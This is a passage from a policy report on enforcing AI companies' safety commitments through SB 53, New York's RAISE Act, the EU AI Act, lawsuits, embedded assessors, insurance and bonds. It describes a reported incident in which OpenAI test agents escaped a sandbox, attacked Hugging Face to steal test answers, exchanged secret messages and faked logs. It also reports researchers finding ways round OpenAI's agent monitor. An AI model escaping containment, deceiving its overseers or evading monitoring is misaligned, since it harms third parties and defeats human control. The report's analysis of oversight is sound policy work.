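California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a company that breaks any of these duties. That maximum is less than one day's revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold. Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so if he declines, watchdog groups and injured people cannot use the law to take the company to court. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis.

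The law does better at making changes visible. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which turns one of the Seoul promises into a legal duty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could check later whether a company had hidden an inconvenient fact.

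SB 53 allows for fines, but it is also a way to gather evidence for future policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. This checking had made little progress by August 2026, when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying," according to Mission Local.

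### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting rule

The hearing was about an incident that seemed to be just what the law was meant for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off their usual safeguards and confined the models to an environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, KQED reports.

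OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but SB 53 may not have required it to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the law's four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has several conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
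2. It does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
3. The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. They were less sure of the first, since nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The third seemed hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage.

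Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold." Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another research group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than when Snow spoke. The third condition is still a matter of judgment, and under the law the company that would have to report itself makes that judgment first.

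The Assembly's analysis helps explain the gap. Another late amendment narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The amendments also exempted companies' risk assessments of models they use internally from the public disclosure rules, so only the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, in confidence. Arnold and Llerena instead recommend that companies report anything that reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. A rule that requires reports only after harm has the same weakness as complaints to ASCE about dams, which usually come after a dam has failed.

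In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to tighten security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that would struggle to pay for compliance. An established company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule, much as ASCE's members had one for supporting their ban on price bidding, so legislators have to judge the rule by what it would prevent.

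### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. In 1975, IEEE asked a court to recognise a similar protection for the BART engineers, but the case settled before any ruling.

California's whistleblower protection for AI workers covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a danger may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), critics object that late amendments weakened the safeguards they had sought and narrowed eligibility, including by removing contractors. California's general whistleblower law may still protect other employees who report that their company has broken a state law, and since January it has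 been a violation of state law for a company to ignore its own framework.

An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can get a court order and lawyers' fees but no damages, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). Such a law might have helped the BART engineers hold out for a better settlement, but it would not have replaced the wages they lost in the meantime.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to give the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised report on employees' disclosures to him, starting in 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. If the first reports show no disclosures, legislators will have some reason to suspect that employees do not trust the protection.

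### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects.

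The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California has no higher penalty for repeat violations. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and Davis Polk notes that the office and the state's attorney general will each enforce parts of it. A specialist office may notice breaches that a general prosecutor would miss, and enforcement no longer depends on one official's continued attention.

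Illinois has passed a third law of this type, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two. All three laws define a reportable incident the same way, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable under any of them.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union starts from a duty that does not depend on what a company has promised. Under its AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks," meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market, since 2 August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety agrees to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories,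 according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A company that refuses to sign, or signs and then writes a weak framework, still has to reduce the risks. This is the main difference from SB 53, under which a company that promises little has few obligations.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore at least €15 million, more than ten times California's maximum for one violation.

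The EU postponed other parts of the Act but kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists both delays.

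The European Commission has been cautious so far. It spent the year before August 2026 in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies, and an official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to continue a "constructive dialogue." An association of small European technology companies complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with silence. The attack came about two weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, so its silence in July is weak evidence of how it will use its new powers. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

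### How a safety promise can break consumer law

Long before these laws, American consumer protection law could apply to a company's public promises. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their choices. States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it applies to a blog post or an interview as much as to a formal framework.

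Deception is harder to prove for a promise about the future than for a statement about the present. A company that says it monitors every test when it doesn't is making a false statement. But if a company promises to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety over four years, as OpenAI did in 2023, and then devotes less, it may simply have changed its mind. The state would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is therefore fairly safe from a charge of deception.

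California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

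No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But sharing a problem with other companies is a weak defence to a charge of having misled people about it. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since, and the company could argue that the two incident counts used different definitions.

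The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Two likely reasons are the reporting rule's narrow scope and the stronger remedies under the older laws. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and court orders to change those practices, whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only a fine.

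### Complaints, investigations and penalties so far

Nobody is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

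OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had explained this in the model's safety report. The dispute is over one sentence that OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI published its preferred reading of it when it released the model. An engineer before ASCE's conduct committee could never have done that. If courts accept such clarifications, a company can avoid most breaches by interpreting its promises in its own favor. Bonta does not appear to have taken any public action on the allegation.

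State officials have been more active under other laws:

- Reuters reported in February that Bonta was setting up a programme to hold AI companies accountable and investigating xAI over sexual images that its chatbot had made of people without their consent (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, Reuters, 2026).
- On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation of its law on deceptive practices.
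- Later that month a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).
- On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after several states had jointly demanded answers.
- California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later.

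The Florida case is unusual because the state Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable. AI companies' commitments don't normally make individuals liable. If the claim succeeds, it will give executives a reason to care about their company's promises that a fine on the company cannot.

California sued about four months after the attack, while Missouri's licensing board took two and a half years to file its complaint over the Hyatt Regency collapse. California was faster partly because OpenAI had already published much of the evidence. Filing a case is far from winning it, but the attorney general did not have to wait for a member to complain or for another court to finish, and he could compel OpenAI to answer.

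### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overturning a state law would still require a court ruling or an act of Congress.

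In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group said the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress is not known to have passed the draft or any similar bill by early December. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed every such move since the executive order, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

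SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and New York's law has a similar provision. A federal law that overrode the states without replacing their rules would remove the duty to follow a framework. Even the possibility of such a law weakens enforcement a little, because a company may expect the state law to be overridden before a case against it ends.

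### What a $1 million fine can deter

Suppose a company could make an extra $20 million by releasing a model a month early, which would break one promise in its framework. Suppose also that the attorney general has a 20 percent chance of finding out, suing and winning, and that the court would then impose the maximum fine of $1 million. The gain and the probability are invented. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, so the company comes out $19.8 million ahead. If enforcement were certain, it would still come out $19 million ahead.

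The table applies the same assumptions to other penalties. The last row also assumes that the company has worldwide turnover of $20 billion, that the release breaks the EU's rules, and that the Commission imposes the maximum fine.

| Penalty | Maximum | Expected penalty at 20% | What remains of the $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | $19.8 million |
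| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | $19.4 million |
| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $120 million | A loss of $100 million |

If the chance of enforcement is 20 percent, a penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter the early release. Penalties under SB 53 could reach that sum only if a court counted each day, customer or broken promise as a separate violation, and no court has yet had to decide how to count them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, two defendants would together owe $100 million after 20,000 violations each, and a popular chatbot has many more customers than that. The EU's maximum penalty would deter this release even at about a 4 percent chance of enforcement.

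Even if the state took the company's whole $20 million profit as well as the $1 million fine whenever it won, the company would still gain $15.8 million on average. The expected cost would be 0.2 × $21 million, or $4.2 million, because the company would keep everything in the four cases out of five in which nobody catches it.

The result reverses for SB 53 alone if the gain is smaller than $200,000. Companies may gain less than that from breaking many of the law's duties, such as publishing a document on time, so the fine should deter those violations reasonably well. It is far too small to influence a decision about whether to delay a major model. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," so a company that skipped them could save a lot.

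The calculation counts only the fine. A company could also lose customers, staff and investors if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules. If those losses came to $100 million or more, they would deter the early release even though the fine could not. SB 53 would then work mainly by making embarrassment more likely and better founded, because an official with subpoena powers would have established the facts. However, drug companies in Britain kept breaking their industry's code despite public rulings against them.

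### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

If the state can punish a company only for breaking promises that the company chose to make, its lawyers' safest course is to promise less. A voluntary framework can be ambitious because failing to follow it brings only some embarrassment. Once a breach becomes illegal, companies tend to change "we will" to "we may," which leaves few firm commitments for the law to enforce.

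The timing fits this prediction, since Anthropic removed its promise to pause 54 days after SB 53 took effect. But the $1 million fine is a poor explanation for the removal, because the long pause that Anthropic wanted to avoid would have cost it far more. In December 2025, the company had also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the promise to pause may never have been enforceable under the law.

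Companies were also weakening their frameworks before SB 53 became law. xAI replaced its promise to notify law enforcement with "may notify" in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the bill. It could have been preparing for the law, but companies already had plenty of commercial reasons to loosen their promises. Not all revisions since then have weakened frameworks. Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers in April 2026, three months after California became able to penalise companies for breaking their promises.

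OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project is better evidence for the objection. OpenAI published a narrower reading of an ambiguous sentence in its framework and then cited the ambiguity in its defence, so it did not need to delete a safeguard. A company that had defined exactly when the safeguard applied could not have used that defence. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, even if none of them weakens a promise on purpose.

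A fair test would compare companies just above the $500 million threshold with those just below it. If only the larger ones replaced firm promises with vague ones after January 2026, the law would be the likely cause. There are probably too few companies near the threshold for a reliable answer, but researchers could still use Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria to score each framework before and after that date.

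Legislators can limit the problem by setting some requirements that apply regardless of what a company promises. The EU does this with a separate duty to reduce systemic risks, backed by a fine large enough to matter. California requires a framework to cover certain subjects but lets the company decide how strict to be on each. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. Requiring companies to state each threshold in terms an outsider could test would remove the advantage of ambiguity, although a company could respond by setting its thresholds very high.

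## Outside assessors and proposals for an AI industry body with penalties

Even when a company states its thresholds in testable terms, outsiders need access to run the tests. In the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team that would check whether the company kept its safety commitments. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he compared the team to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day.

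The assessors at AI companies work for private organisations and are there because those companies invited them, whereas a bank supervisor works for a government that can fine the bank or close it.

### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR access to its internal systems (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

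METR published two reports on 5 November, based on work that had begun before the announcement. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, only somewhat more than ACM's investigators spent investigating how conference papers were reviewed.

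One report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. Crossing a threshold can determine which promises apply, but it does not itself break a promise. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's own interpretation of evidence that nobody else could see.

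According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers, which is believable because the report was about how Anthropic had sped up its own research. METR could disclose the redactions and say which of its findings depended on them, so readers know how much is missing but have to trust METR about what it contained.

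### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in November with four smaller projects, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
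- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an engineer hesitate to report her manager.

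OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a manager ignored a failed safety test. If the test left no record and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but a breach that only a witness can prove may stay hidden. Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot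 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential.

METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI show how much the terms can differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
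| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, Gyges argues | It ends after six weeks, and OpenAI would have to agree the details of a planned follow-up |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment but has used free tokens, meaning free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |

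The restriction on internal models is the most serious of Transluce's terms. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and under this restriction Transluce could not publish its findings about such a model. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the organisation under review.

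A company can also limit an inquiry by agreeing on its scope in advance. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had written to one another. But according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope excluded how the behavior had arisen during training. That was probably the most important question for preventing another attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The new projects at OpenAI do cover training, which is an improvement.

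Outside assessors have already changed what one company does. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on three weeks of trying to evade the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways around it, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began their work. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. No penalty was necessary, but OpenAI already had reason to want effective monitoring because its agents had attacked another company. A recommendation to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of whether assessors can influence a company without penalties.

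### Money and dependence

In 2000, the accountants' oversight board lost its inquiry into auditors' independence because the firms it was examining funded the board. METR, by contrast, relies on a wide range of donors, so no single AI company could stop its work by refusing to pay. METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

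METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and tokens. It could not do much of its work without that access. If METR published something that infuriated Anthropic, the company could not cut METR's budget, but it could decline to invite METR back. Gyges considers this decisive, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

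Gyges is right about authority. But METR has shown more independence than one would expect from his argument, since it publicly questioned whether Anthropic had judged its own threshold correctly. It also agreed that the risk was low, which made the criticism easier to accept. If METR ever concludes that a company's risk is unacceptably high, it will be clearer how independent METR is and how much criticism the company tolerates.

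Goodfire is a more awkward case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. The project may be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but an organisation whose main audience is the company it examines is less likely to expose a broken promise.

Outside assessors make it more likely that somebody notices a breach and has evidence of it, but they do little about jurisdiction. Where nobody has the authority to impose a formal penalty, the expected penalty would still be zero even if an assessor raised the chance of noticing a breach from 10 to 90 percent. An assessor can embarrass the company, or resign and say why, as auditors sometimes do. Any heavier sanction requires a public official to act. For example, a published report could give California's attorney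 general a reason to investigate a breach of SB 53, and he could then demand the evidence that the company had redacted.

### The Frontier Model Forum

An industry body could in principle act on an assessor's findings without the state. The AI industry's closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members' fees fund the forum, which publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

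The Forum does not inspect its members or judge complaints about them. It does not appear to have published any rule for fining, suspending or expelling a company. The chemical industry's association in the 1990s could at least expel a member, although it never did.

Adding a power of expulsion would achieve little. An expelled company would lose access to meetings, working groups and some warnings about threats, but it could keep selling its models. The other members might also lose out, because they would no longer hear about the expelled company's security problems. And the Forum's rules would not apply to a company that never joined, such as xAI.

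### Nuclear and financial models for an AI body

One idea is to turn the Forum, or a similar body, into an AI version of INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspection body. Its inspectors would visit each company regularly and show their ratings to the other chief executives. This would fix the first step, because inspections wouldn't depend on complaints, and it would produce evidence. The ratings would act as a penalty only if executives cared what their rivals thought.

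The nuclear utilities had a regulator that could close a plant, an insurer that read the inspectors' reports, and little competition with one another. INPO could share what it learned at one plant with all the others. AI companies compete intensely, and Anthropic's redactions show how unwilling an AI company is to let its rivals learn how it works. An AI inspectorate would probably have to employ people with no connection to any rival. It would probably also have to keep its evidence from executives at rival companies, whose disapproval is supposed to matter, though it could still show them the ratings.

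The financial industry has a stronger model in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A similar body for AI would fix nearly every step where voluntary codes fail. But FINRA has these powers only because federal law requires most brokers to join a body of its kind, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. Courts have been tightening the SEC's supervision of FINRA. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

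No law requires AI companies to join an industry body in order to do business, and no federal agency exists to supervise a private regulator for them. A draft executive order on self-regulation for frontier developers circulated in the White House in 2026 but had stalled by late August, according to *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026). Such an order could not by itself make membership compulsory, as the law does for brokers, because that would take an act of Congress.

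Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called self-regulation an important first step but argued that government would have to make sure companies complied. FINRA is fairly good evidence for their view. It is a private body, but its penalties work because brokers cannot legally do business without registering with it.

### Licensed private auditors

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed letting several private regulators compete. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators that could deliver them, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulator would inspect the company and enforce the rules, and the government would withdraw the regulator's licence if it did the job badly. This would solve the problems of noticing violations, gathering evidence and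 having jurisdiction over the company.

If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open*. They found that if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behavior, companies adjust to how hard their regulator is looking, and the regulator has little reason to look harder. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when one misses something it should have caught. The government would then need some way to discover what the regulator missed, so it could not delegate the whole task.

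Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a company certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Losing the certificate would end that protection, which could be worth far more to the company than a $1 million fine, so the private body would have a serious penalty to impose. But if the body is lax, its certificate may also block lawsuits by people who are harmed.

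Auditing is further along than either of these. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding paper defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits need deep access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI also supported the Illinois law that will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries.

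In the summer of 2026 AVERI tested a way to get access without exposing secrets. Google supplied a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI supplied test questions. Both went in encrypted form into a protected computer that ran only code the two sides had approved. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI, and it took less than 5 percent more computing. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the computer was secure. Despite these limits, the pilot weakens the argument that companies cannot allow serious tests without risking their secrets. Looking through training records or interviewing staff would still expose secrets.

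AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, although it accepts credits for using their models. That may work for a small institute, but annual audits of the whole industry would cost more than donors are likely to give. Brundage has suggested pooled funding from the industry, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. Under that rule, auditors would not have to fear losing a client. He cites financial auditing as a warning, and American public companies still choose their own auditors.

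Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse." A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed standards, but AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

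Her objection applies much more to some promises than to others. An auditor could establish today whether a company monitored every training run, protected its model weights as it said it did, or reported an incident on time, but could not certify that a model is safe. If the public took a clean audit to mean that the model was safe, the audit could do harm, as Arthur Andersen's clean peer review might have done if Enron had not collapsed first.

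### Compulsory insurance and forfeited bonds

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for certain harms and requiring them to carry insurance. Cristian Trout makes a similar case in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), using nuclear power as the precedent. The insurer would want to inspect the company because it would have to pay for an accident, and it could raise the premium or refuse cover if the company ignored its promises. If the law required cover, a refusal would stop the company from operating.

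Insurance therefore makes violations easier to detect and prove, and it lets a private company, the insurer, impose a penalty without a trial. But insurers lack a record of AI losses from which to set premiums. The table uses invented figures to show the premium that would just cover an insurer's average cost for a possible loss of $10 billion.

| Chance of the loss in a year | Premium that covers it |
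|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million |

If experts cannot agree which row is right, the insurer cannot reliably tell a careful company from a careless one. Even at the middle row, a safeguard that halved the risk would save the company only $5 million a year in premiums, too little to persuade it to give up a $20 million gain. An insurer also has no reason to worry about losses beyond the limit of its liability. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers in general do less to prevent harm than enthusiasts suppose. Trout himself does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation. Insurance would probably work best for accidents that are costly but survivable and happen often enough to learn from.

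A company that posts a bond hands over money in advance and loses that money if it breaks its promise. Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings (1990) proposed this for environmental risks in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management*. A company would deposit enough to cover the worst plausible damage and get the money back as it showed that the damage had not happened. Coal mining companies in the United States have to post bonds, or an equivalent guarantee, to cover the cost of restoring the land. The idea is much less developed for AI.

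A bond depends less on new law than the other proposals do. A company could deposit $500 million with a trustee and let an arbitrator decide whether it had broken a specific promise. The contract would give the arbitrator jurisdiction, which a promise alone would not, and nobody would have to collect the money afterwards. If the company had a 20 percent chance of forfeiting the bond, the expected penalty would be $100 million. If it could have earned 5 percent more a year on the money elsewhere, the bond would cost it $25 million a year even if it kept the promise.

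The contract would have to define a breach precisely. OpenAI and the Midas Project could not agree on what one sentence in a safety framework required, and with $500 million at stake, both sides would contest the wording harder. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a contract term that exists only to punish, so the sum would need some relation to the expected harm. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy add that many companies cannot afford to tie up so much money. This might be a problem for small AI companies, though perhaps not for the largest.

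The main obstacle is that no company has to post a bond, and a company that posted one alone would bear a cost its rivals avoided. The companies could solve this by agreeing to post bonds together, but antitrust law applies to agreements among competitors.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

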